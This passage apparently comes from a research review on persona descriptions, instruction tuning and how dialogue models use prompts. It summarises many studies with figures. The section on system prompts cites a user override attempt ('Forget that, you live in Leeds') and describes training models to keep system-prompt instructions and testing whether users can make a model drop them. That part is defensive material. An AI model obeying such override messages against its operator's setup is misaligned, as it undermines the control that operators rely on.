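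Wording the prompt more carefully helped only a little. Asking Llama 3.1 to reason step by step lowered its overuse score from 0.917 to 0.867, and asking it to revise its own draft hardly changed the score (0.913). Shin and colleagues got a larger reduction, to 0.743, by subtracting an activation direction. Someone who can't modify the model's activations can filter the persona before each turn, but if the filter wrongly drops the sentence about London, the model will have to invent an answer to "Where do you live?"

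A compromise is to give the model the full persona and point out the most relevant sentence. In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose that sentence, or to answer that none was needed. The next prompt then included the full persona and singled out the chosen sentence. This worked better than giving the full persona alone or singling out a random sentence.

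Rewording the personas lowered the consistency score of the best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.909 to 0.625. This drop may exaggerate the problem, because the replies shared almost as many words with the real ones as before (BLEU-1, a measure of shared words, fell from 25.1 to 24.9). Part of the drop could come from the classifier used to score consistency, if it fails to match replies with paraphrased personas.

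### Facts or style

A PERSONA-CHAT persona contains facts and tastes but almost nothing about how the person writes. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) argue that such short personas may change what a simulated speaker says but not how the speaker says it. They generated 743,010 personas with separate layers for background and style. For the woman in London, the background layer would contain her age, job and native language. The style layer would contain her capitalisation, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typing errors, a few verbal quirks and a typical message.

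Doan and colleagues then had models rewrite users' messages to chatbots in the voice of such a persona without changing the request. Another language model judged that 67.1% of the rewrites adopted the persona's style and 96.6% kept the intent. The rewrites nearly always followed the persona's emoji habits but followed its punctuation and capitalisation only moderately. Messages grew longer for long-winded personas but barely shrank for terse ones.

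They also compared two formats for the style description, a passage of one or two sentences and a list with a separate entry for each habit, using the same personas and rewriting model. The judge found the list more faithful to the style, and both formats preserved the request equally well. Telling the model to use at most two markers, such as slang, emoji or sign-offs, in each message helped prevent caricature. Adjusting how often quirks applied had no consistent effect.

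A speaker's typical vocabulary may be the most useful style information. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that rewrites text in a fictional character's style. Removing the component that carries the character's typical vocabulary lowered the system's main style score from 0.632 to 0.563. Removing the description of either sentence structure or pragmatic style lowered the score by only about a third as much.

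The opposite approach is to give only background and let the model infer the style. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses personas that combine interests and jobs with attributes such as age, education and native language. It deliberately leaves out linguistic features to get varied writing without reinforcing stereotypes. That seems reasonable for simulating a varied population, but for one particular woman it replaces her way of writing with the model's guess about people like her. Such guesses can be crude. When Doan and colleagues first let models choose an occupation for each region, the Swiss personas were mostly watchmakers and software engineers. Sampling the occupation independently fixed this.

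### Instructions or examples

The writer can also show how the speaker talks instead of describing it. In *Controlling Personality Style in Dialogue with Zero-Shot Prompt-Based Learning*, Ramirez, Alsalihy and colleagues (2023) compared prompts on PERSONAGE. This dataset contains about 88,000 restaurant recommendations in five personality styles, such as agreeable, disagreeable and extravert. The model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion parameters), had to express a personality and state the right facts about a restaurant.

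One kind of prompt contained only examples, each pairing a record of a restaurant's attributes, including a personality field, with a finished recommendation. The other kind put the record into plain words and introduced each recommendation as "a rewrite of the text which is agreeable". Both kinds contained examples, so the comparison tested adding an instruction to examples rather than replacing examples with an instruction.

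With ten examples of the desired personality, both prompts nearly always produced the right style. The instruction-style prompt got more of the facts right, with 78.2% against 65.8% after the researchers generated several candidates and picked the best. The prompts differed more when the examples mixed all five personalities. About 20% of the outputs from the demonstration-only prompt then had the right style, as expected by chance, so its personality field had no visible effect. With the instruction, 38% to 56% of outputs had the right style, depending on the number of examples. When the examples vary in style, the model needs a written instruction specifying which style to follow. The plain-text format may explain some of the improvement, because the experiment changed the format and the instruction together.

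With the instruction-style prompt, the model got fewer facts right when given 36 examples of one personality (73.7%) than when given ten. The best result, 78.5%, came from ten examples chosen to differ from one another. Examples about restaurants even carried the personality over to descriptions of video games, where about 97% of the outputs had the right style. Ramirez and colleagues still recommended fine-tuned models for real use because those got 99% of the restaurant facts right. Jurassic-1 is an old model, and current models would probably make far fewer factual errors.

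Results from experiments on conversation are less consistent. Li, Liu and colleagues gave four language models a persona, with and without two example dialogues, and used a classifier to measure whether the replies agreed with the persona. Two annotators also rated 100 replies for coherence on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Model | Agreement, no examples | Agreement, two examples | Coherence, no examples | Coherence, two examples |
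|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.809 | 0.884 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.670 | 0.825 | 2.20 | 2.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.641 | 0.870 | 2.36 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.219 | 2.49 | 2.16 |

Examples increased agreement with the persona for the three commercial models but reduced it sharply for the small open one. Coherence fell for all four. The commercial models may simply have included more of the persona whether or not it fitted, and this type of classifier gives higher scores for that.

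Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* that adjusting the instructions was the most effective and cheapest way to improve a model's replies on Chinese dialogues between real people. Choosing example dialogues at random worked better than the other selection methods, and choosing examples with the same context as the current conversation worked worst. Pu and colleagues think random examples help because they are more varied, which fits the PERSONAGE result. Adding more examples improved the replies even when the researchers scrambled the examples' content, so the examples can't have worked mainly by conveying facts about a speaker.

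Examples matter more for a pretrained model without instruction tuning, because it continues text and may not follow a direct request. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used short stories to establish characters for such models, and two to five stories worked better than one.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) put five pieces of an author's writing in the prompt and asked models to reproduce the tone, word choice and sentence structure. It concluded that even with these samples, models still struggle to imitate the style of everyday authors.

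## Training a model to follow task descriptions

A pretrained model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request isn't always an answer. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and might continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", as if the text were a list of requests. Developers now train nearly all chat models to answer instead.

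### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well a model could perform tasks without being trained to follow task descriptions. They gave tasks to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, purely as text. A zero-shot prompt contained no worked examples, a one-shot prompt contained one, and a few-shot prompt contained as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100.

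| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Translation is the clearest test of a description because its zero-shot prompt described the task, while only some of the other tasks used a prompt in ordinary language.

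Giving GPT-3 one Romanian sentence with its English translation nearly doubled its translation score, and 63 more pairs added less than a point. GPT-3 couldn't have learned Romanian from one sentence, so it must already have been able to translate it, and the description failed to bring out that ability. A single example didn't always help, though. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with many. Brown and colleagues suspect that it needed several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format.

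### The instruction-tuning procedure

In 2021 two groups tried to close this gap by training models on written task descriptions. They used much the same procedure.

1. Collect existing datasets that pair inputs with correct answers, and group them by type of task, such as translation or summarisation.
2. Write several templates for each dataset that turn an item into a request and an answer in ordinary language.
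3. Set aside every dataset of one or more task types.
4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a mixture of the rest, so that the correct answer becomes more probable after the request.
5. Test the model, without examples, on the task types set aside.

Holding out single datasets would be a weaker test, because a model trained on one set of film reviews has already been trained on the task in another set.

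Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. A dataset might store the premise "Anna works in London", the hypothesis "Anna works in England" and the label 0, which means "implied". One template has the input "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and uses the label to pick the answer from the list "yes, maybe, no". For this item, it produces the request "If Anna works in London is true, is it also true that Anna works in England?" and the answer "yes". If the hypothesis were "Anna works in advertising", the label would be 1 and the answer "maybe". Other templates reverse a task, for example by asking for a film review that expresses a given opinion.

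To score a test item, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers and took the highest.

### FLAN and T0

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. They used 62 datasets in twelve clusters, with ten templates per dataset. To test each cluster, they trained a separate model without that cluster or any that was too similar. FLAN, given no examples, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 also had none, and on 10 when GPT-3 had examples. These counts use whichever template did best on a separate set of labelled items, so they somewhat overstate how well FLAN performs from descriptions alone.

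The training helped little when a task already looked like ordinary text. FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven datasets testing common sense and pronoun reference, many of which were written as unfinished sentences.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) introduced the other model, T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They started from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and held out four task types at once, including NLI. Thirty-six contributors wrote the templates and were encouraged to be creative. In one template, the writer is an administrator of the website Quora who needs to know whether two posts contain the same question and can be merged.

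T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Sanh and colleagues reported the median score across all templates rather than the best, which makes the result more convincing. They also tested GPT-3 on one NLI dataset with ten different prompt wordings. The wording that Brown and colleagues had published scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 53%, little better than guessing.

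Instructions can also lower a model's performance. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a passage, T0 did worse than GPT-3. Removing the instructions from the prompt raised T0's median score from 33.7% to 57.9%.

### Varying the tasks, the model and the instructions

Both groups changed parts of their training setup and retrained their models. Wei and colleagues found that scores on held-out tasks kept rising as they added training clusters, up to the seven they tried, although the sentiment analysis cluster added almost nothing.

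Sanh and colleagues also varied the number of templates. A single template per dataset already helped a lot. Going from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 test datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across wordings on 7. Adding more datasets also raised scores, but didn't consistently make the model less sensitive to wording. Training on varied wordings therefore seems to reduce this sensitivity more than training on varied tasks does. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, extra templates had almost no effect, perhaps because their templates were more alike.

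The groups got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at new tasks, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw improvement at 3 billion. In later work, even models with about a billion parameters have benefited from training on instructions, so the threshold Wei and colleagues found was probably specific to how they trained FLAN.

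Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions mattered, or only the practice on many tasks. They trained one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", and another with a label naming the task and dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The first model was at a slight disadvantage because it saw instructions only in the test. The second is better evidence that instructions matter, because it did worse even when the test used labels like those in its training. A model can infer little from the label of a dataset it has never seen, whereas a new instruction is made of familiar words. Speaker embeddings have the same limitation as labels, since an embedding can't represent a person until training has fitted it to her data.

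Even after instruction tuning, adding examples to the prompt improved FLAN's results on every task cluster, especially where the output was long or complicated, and made the choice of template matter less. Soft prompts also worked better with FLAN than with the original model.

### InstructGPT

FLAN and T0 learned mostly from academic datasets with short, checkable answers. But classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore trained GPT-3 in three steps, using customers' requests and some written by a team of about 40 contractors.

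1. The contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 trained on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked four to nine model outputs for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the outputs they preferred. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model towards outputs with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. This step used 31,000 prompts.

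For each pair of outputs in the second step, the reward model's loss is

−log σ(score of the preferred output − score of the other), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The difference between two outputs' scores therefore predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. If the scores differ by 2, for example, the prediction is 88%.

The contractors preferred the finished model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Most of the test prompts came from people who had been using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have favoured InstructGPT, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

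GPT-3 did better with a carefully chosen prefix of examples, which came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour writing prefixes. InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against this version, 78% against a GPT-3 trained on FLAN's data, and 79% against one trained on T0's. The contractors rated the models trained on FLAN's and T0's data about the same as GPT-3 with the prefix, so for customers' requests, an hour or two of prompt writing helped about as much as training on a million academic examples.

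### Measuring instruction following today

This work is now dated, and so is FLAN's method of measuring success by testing a model on task types held out of its training. Developers now train models on so many kinds of tasks, sometimes including instruction data in pretraining, that an outsider can rarely be sure a task type is new to a model.

One way to test how well a model follows instructions is to compare whole answers, as Ouyang and colleagues did. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, has a language model choose between two models' answers and corrects for differences in length. Another way is to check explicit constraints. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors recorded whether an output obeyed instructions such as a limit of two paragraphs, and a program can now do much of this checking. Both tests are needed, because a judge may like an answer that ignores a constraint, and a useless answer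 can satisfy every constraint.

Current models do well on many tasks without examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, GPT-3 got 57.6% right without examples and 65.4% with them. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, which has less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters, scored between 91.8% and 95.8% across seven general-purpose prompts. Much of the improvement presumably comes from better knowledge of science rather than better use of instructions.

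Wording still matters, however. On grade-school maths problems, the same model's scores ranged from 47% to 83% across the same seven prompts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) identifies one possible cause. Models learn to associate certain grammatical patterns with certain topics, and then rely partly on those patterns when they respond to an instruction.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

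Good results with a description don't prove that the model used its meaning. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 NLI templates, many of them deliberately bad.

| Kind of template | Text added to the premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
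| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | Nothing |

They then trained models on between 4 and 256 labelled items in each format, except for GPT-3, which got 16 examples in its prompt. However many examples they had, the models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates slowed some models but not others, and models did much worse with null templates. The words used for the answers had a larger effect than the instruction. In one model trained on 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" changed median accuracy by 22 points.

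This matters less than it seems to, because a model can learn the task from 32 labelled items even when the instruction doesn't describe it. The zero-shot results are more relevant to someone who has only a description. Most models did little better than chance zero-shot, but T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind. Even so, T0++ scored 78% on NLI when asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. A model that had judged the grammar would have scored about 53%.

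Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, raised a similar doubt about instruction tuning. According to Hewitt and colleagues' summary, removing either the task description or the worked example from the instructions, but not both, hurt performance less than expected.

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand*, Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with bad instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this with online workers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that it was only half true. When people were given two sentences and an irrelevant remark, they mostly did natural language inference (NLI) anyway. With a remark about Middle English inflections, they got 79% right, and four models got between 67% and 83%. Ignoring an irrelevant sentence is sensible, so that part of the objection to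 the models' understanding fails.

The part about misleading instructions was better supported. The researchers chose items on which NLI and the task in the instruction had opposite answers. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0 on NLI. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1, so they gave the NLI answer every time instead of following the instruction. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot between instructions.

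In 2026 experiments, Batorski and colleagues had a language model write system prompts that did not mention the task and were based instead on a tone, a ritual or a persona. They kept the prompts that gave the best accuracy, had the model vary them, and repeated this for three rounds. With the selected prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for prompts that an optimiser had written for each benchmark. For three other models, the unrelated prompts came within about a percentage point of the best alternative.

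The experiment shows that a text can improve results through something other than its stated meaning, but this doesn't imply that models disregard instructions. The question was still in the input, so the model could see what the task was, and the unrelated prompts also had to tell it to answer the question directly. Each winning prompt was the best of roughly a hundred candidates tested on labelled data. The standard prompts' score of 47% on grade-school maths is so low for this model that some of its replies were probably too long, or in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

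The evidence suggests that later models use the meaning of a description, but not reliably enough to assume they will. Someone testing a description should therefore run the same test with an unrelated text of similar length. If the scores are the same, the description's meaning probably didn't help.

### Instruction following without instruction tuning

Hewitt and colleagues found that a model can learn to follow instructions without training on any. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the answers from 1,030 instruction-answer pairs, then used AlpacaEval to compare it with the same model fine-tuned on the full pairs.

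| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Trained on answers only | 43.3% |
| Trained on maths problems | 23.7% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% |
| Trained on requests for Python code | 16.9% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

The rules, none of which referred to the instruction, steadily raised the probability of ending the reply, penalised repeated tokens, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts.

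The explanation seems to be that the pretrained model already associates instructions with suitable answers. In 80.4% of cases, it gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to a different instruction, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. But it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer. Training on answers makes answers in general more probable, and the existing association then favors the right one. Llama 2's pretraining data might have included instructions, but Hewitt and colleagues got similar results with OLMo, whose developers hadn't intentionally included any.

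This result differs from that of Wei and colleagues, whose model did badly when trained without instructions, but the two experiments measured different things. FLAN's training pairs without instructions mostly had short outputs and came from a fixed set of tasks, and the test was accuracy on new tasks. Hewitt and colleagues trained on full answers to varied requests and tested general helpfulness. A model can presumably learn what an answer looks like without instructions, but may still need them to learn precisely what a task requires.

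A model fine-tuned for one purpose may not behave as intended on every prompt. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems gave an ordinary answer instead of a poem. A model fine-tuned on one woman's messages might similarly sound like her on familiar topics and like a general assistant on others.

### System prompts and their priority

Chat software puts special markers around the system prompt, each user message and each reply. The names of the markers seem to matter little, because a model learns what they mean during training. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B", the win rate of the model trained only on answers fell from 43.3% to 41.8%.

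Attention processes system prompt tokens like any others, so nothing in the architecture gives them priority over what a user types later. Developers train the model to give them priority, using methods like those behind InstructGPT. They train it on conversations in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt and the desired reply follows the system prompt, and they reward such replies during reinforcement learning. They also include requests that fit the system prompt, which the model should carry out, so that it doesn't learn to refuse too much. The developer's own rules rank above the system prompt, so an operator can't use a persona to switch them off.

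Suppose the system prompt says that the speaker is a woman who lives in London, and a user writes, "Forget that, you live in Leeds." A model with this training should keep saying that it lives in London. If the description had been in the user's first message instead, the second message would have had equal priority, and the model could reasonably have switched to Leeds. A description that must hold throughout a conversation, whatever the user says, therefore belongs in the system prompt.

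A task description placed in the system prompt gets the same protection. If the description is "Translate every message into Hindi" and a message contains a question, the model should translate the question rather than answer it. This is hard because the rest of the model's training pushes it to answer questions, so the system prompt should mention this case explicitly.

Priority settles only conflicts between the two texts. It doesn't supply facts that the description leaves out, and it may encourage the overuse that Shin and colleagues observed. It is also a learned tendency that can fail. Batorski and colleagues found that directly telling a model what to do, such as always to give an even number, usually had less effect than the best unrelated prompt from their search. They had picked that prompt from many candidates, so the comparison was uneven, but the direct command evidently left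 room for improvement. An operator who relies on a persona or task description should test whether user messages can make the model abandon it before releasing the model to users.

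## Producing persona descriptions when none exist

Most speakers have no persona description, so one has to be written. A speaker might have left years of comments on a forum, a single conversation or nothing at all, and the less they left, the more a program has to infer. The program can copy out what the speaker wrote about themselves, predict a persona from one conversation, or have a language model invent one. If there is a record of the speaker's choices, it can also search for the description that predicts those choices best.

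### Extracting what the speaker wrote

In *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018) took personas from an archive of 1.7 billion comments on the discussion site Reddit. They split each user's comments into sentences and kept those that met four conditions:

1. The sentence has between 4 and 20 words or punctuation marks.
2. It contains "I" or "my".
3. It contains a verb.
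4. It contains a noun, a pronoun or an adjective.

The last condition excludes very few sentences because "I" is a pronoun. Both "I was born in London" and "I am feeling happy today" pass, though the second isn't a lasting fact about the speaker. If too many sentences passed, the program chose among them at random. This produced about 5 million personas and 700 million short dialogues, each consisting of a comment and its reply.

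The researchers then trained models to pick the true reply from 100 candidates, after making sure that no persona contained a test reply. The best model, a transformer, had these scores:

| Sentences given to the model | Hits@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 69.1% |
| Up to 20 that meet the conditions | 71.3% |
| Up to 100 that meet the conditions | 74.4% |
| Up to 100 random ones by the same user | 73.8% |
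| Up to 100 random ones by anyone | 66.9% |

Random sentences by the same user worked almost as well, so the four conditions explain little of the gain, although random selection also covered more users, which may have helped it. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a hundred sentences of someone's writing, with their usual topics and vocabulary, whether or not those sentences describe the writer. Stricter selection, using a classifier that kept only sentences resembling PERSONA-CHAT personas, lowered the score from 74.4% to 72.5%.

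The personas affected factual answers. Given the persona "I was born in London" and asked where it came from, the model chose the reply "I'm from London, studying in Scotland", in which the detail about Scotland came from the person who first wrote the reply.

The Reddit data also helped on PERSONA-CHAT, where the model chose among 20 candidate replies. A transformer scored 25.6% when trained only on Reddit, 42.1% when trained only on PERSONA-CHAT, and 60.7% when trained on Reddit and then on PERSONA-CHAT. These scores don't separate the effect of the personas from that of the hundreds of millions of extra conversations.

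Later systems restate an utterance as a short fact instead of copying it. In *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a T5 model to turn an utterance into a triple such as (I, like, swimming), or to mark it as irrelevant to the speaker's persona. They ran the model over 5.6 billion Reddit comments and discarded triples that were malformed, had an unknown kind of attribute, had a long subject or barely resembled the original comment. This left 36 million personas.

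These personas came from the same replies the next model was trained to write, so each persona was usually relevant to its reply. A model trained on these pairs can learn to bring up its persona whether or not it fits the conversation. Hong and colleagues therefore mixed in unrelated personas, which the model had to learn to ignore. Before any training on PERSONA-CHAT, this raised the share of replies that agreed with the persona from 33.8% to 42.7% and lowered the share that contradicted it from 7.4% to 5.8%. Neither figure measures whether the model stopped mentioning its persona when it didn't fit.

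An extraction model can also produce persona facts that an utterance doesn't support. In *Using Natural Language Inference to Improve Persona Extraction from Dialogue*, DeLucia, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on everyday conversations and applied it to role-play in a fantasy world. It extracted a persona from every utterance, because its training data contained almost no utterances without one. For a dragon whose mother was a high priestess, it correctly extracted the mother's profession but also wrongly described the dragon as a priestess.

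To fix this, they used a second model, trained on natural language inference, to check whether the utterance implied each extracted fact. About 90% of the facts failed the check and were dropped. Human raters accepted 68% of the facts that remained, compared with 64% without the filter. The difference could easily be due to chance, since raters judged only 72 of the facts that passed, and the filter also removed most of the acceptable facts. When the candidate facts were generated in other ways, filtering lowered the acceptance rate.

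### Predicting a persona from the conversation

The model with which Zhou and colleagues inferred a persona from the conversation so far has three parts. An encoder reads the conversation and produces an embedding. A persona decoder tries to write out the speaker's true persona from that embedding, and a reply decoder uses the same embedding, together with the conversation, to write the next reply. The persona decoder's loss is

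−Σ log P(pᵢ | p₁ … pᵢ₋₁, h)

where h is the dialogue so far and pᵢ is the i-th token of the true persona. To keep this loss low, the encoder has to put information about the speaker into the embedding. The persona decoder isn't needed after training, so the working system has a predicted embedding and no written persona, though someone can run the decoder to see what the embedding contains. In one case it wrote "I craving eating cake".

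Twenty graduate students chatted with the models and rated them from 1 to 5. They also tried to pick out the model's persona from two options.

| Model | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.13 | 3.17 | 62% |
| True persona | 3.47 | 3.47 | 85% |
| Predicted persona | 3.51 | 3.43 | 85% |

The predicted persona did about as well as the true one, though the model needs some earlier turns to predict it from. When the model predicted the other speaker's persona instead, engagingness rose to 3.59 and consistency fell to 3.31.

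Both the model using the method and the model without a persona scored higher in the second half of conversations than in the first. The method's advantage in hits@1 shrank slightly, from 15.1 points to 13.4, perhaps because a model without a persona can also pick up facts about the speaker from a long conversation. The smaller advantage doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that the method works better in longer conversations, which contain more evidence.

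### Inventing personas in bulk

If there is no text by the speaker, a language model can invent one. The largest early collection of invented personas is Persona Hub, which Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), at Tencent, describe in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They built it in three steps.

1. They gave a model a web page and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A guideline on injections for children, for example, produced a paediatric nurse.
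2. They asked who might be in a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this six times. The nurse led to a child with a chronic illness. This step was meant to reach people who are rarely visible on the web, such as children and beggars.
3. They removed near-duplicates, first by comparing words and then by comparing embeddings, with a similarity limit of 0.9 in both cases.

This left 1,015,863,523 personas, most of them one or two sentences long. Ge and colleagues note that this equals about 13% of the world's population, but they used the personas to vary training data rather than to reproduce that population. A model asked for a maths problem a million times will repeat itself, but it gives different problems when each request names a different persona, such as a chemist or a removal driver. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1.07 million problems generated this way scored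 64.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ge and colleagues compared it only with models trained on other data, so it is unclear how much the personas contributed.

In a direct test of variety, personas with a similarity of 0.9 produced problems with a similarity mostly between 0.6 and 0.75, so even near-duplicate personas gave fairly different problems.

### Comparing invented populations with real ones

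Varied personas are enough for writing maths problems, but a survey forecast also needs each kind of person in the right proportion. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, with about a million personas and six open models. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, sampled from US census data. A language model then added facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed lists, followed by subjective details such as leisure interests and political affiliation. The last type of persona was a free description.

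Each persona then voted in a simulated election. The census-only personas came closest to the real results, and the more the language model had added, the further left the vote moved. With free descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B had the Democrats winning every state in 2024. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, even though those results were probably in the training data. Prompts that encouraged neutrality made little difference. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right instead.

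The drift extended beyond politics. Personas with more invented detail preferred expensive green cars to cheap ordinary ones, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Their descriptions were also more cheerful, full of words like "proud" and "community", with little about hardship. Li, Chen and colleagues think this positive tone helps explain the skewed answers. Invented details also count as evidence about the speaker on the Bayesian account of prompting.

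Other researchers report that detail helps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepPersona*, sampled hundreds of attributes per persona from a large taxonomy and narrowed the gap between simulated and real survey answers by 31.7%. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) also argues for more detailed profiles, which it builds by starting with census data and having a model fill in the rest. These findings may be compatible with those of Li, Chen and colleagues, since *DeepPersona* controls which details the model adds and was compared with other synthetic personas. But a census sample guarantees the right proportions only for the attributes in the census, and the skew that Li, Chen and colleagues found came from details the model added afterwards.

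In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested existing persona collections by having models answer a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and comparing the answers with those of a million people. One of their measures was the Fréchet distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same averages and the same spread. With Qwen2.5-72B, it was 1.09 without personas, 0.92 with 5,000 personas from Persona Hub and 0.58 with 5,000 that GPT-4o had written. By this measure, the Persona Hub sample was less realistic than GPT-4o's, even though it was drawn from a billion personas.

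Their own method starts with over 160,000 personas that a model wrote from real people's blogs, tweets and Reddit posts. Each persona answers the questionnaire and gets the weight

w = (density of such answers among people) / (density among personas)

If a pattern of answers is three times as common among people as among the personas, the personas that give it get a weight of 3. The method keeps the 70% of personas with the highest weights. It then uses optimal transport to match these personas to individual people's answers, and samples the closest matches more often. Hu and colleagues report a better fit on this questionnaire and on six other sets of human data.

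Because the method fits the model's answers rather than the personas themselves, a set fitted with one model may not suit another. For example, if a model makes every persona too agreeable, the selection will favour disagreeable personas to compensate. The method also can't add kinds of people who are missing from the original pool.

A set of simulated users can have the wrong mix of behaviour even if every conversation is plausible. They might, for example, explore a topic at length too often and give short commands too rarely. In *Beyond Individual Personas*, Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026) grouped real conversations by the user's behaviour and generated new ones from each group in the same proportions. Averaged over 12 kinds of behaviour, the divergence from real conversations (0 means identical proportions) was 0.177, compared with 0.234 for the best existing method. Their method should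 have had some advantage because it used statistics from the real data that the others lacked, but the remaining divergence is large.

Persona collections keep growing. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive, with up to 1,290 attributes each and rules to exclude incompatible combinations. In a controlled study of 400 trials, its agents correctly showed or withheld an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. The study tested whether agents follow their personas, which they can do even if the simulated population has the wrong proportions of different kinds of people.

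### Optimising a profile against the user's choices

A description of a person can be judged by how accurately it lets a model predict that person's recorded choices. Two methods from 2025 use this idea to write profiles of a model's users. Both start from pairs of replies in which the user preferred one to the other.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call their method SynthesizeMe, also the title of their paper. It trains no weights and works in three steps.

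1. A language model guesses which reply the user preferred and explains why. The program keeps the explanations that led to correct guesses. It does this ten times with different subsets of the pairs, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it had held back.
2. The model writes a persona from those explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the program repeats the first step to find the most informative past choices, and adds them to the prompt as examples.

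The researchers tested the result on people who had compared chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena or in PRISM, a study with participants from 75 countries. A typical user had 7 comparisons in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in PRISM. The table gives the percentage of new choices that Llama models predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Information about the user | Arena, 8B model | Arena, 70B model | PRISM, 8B model | PRISM, 70B model |
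|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Persona | 59.2 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 |
| Examples | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 61.6 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 57.0 |

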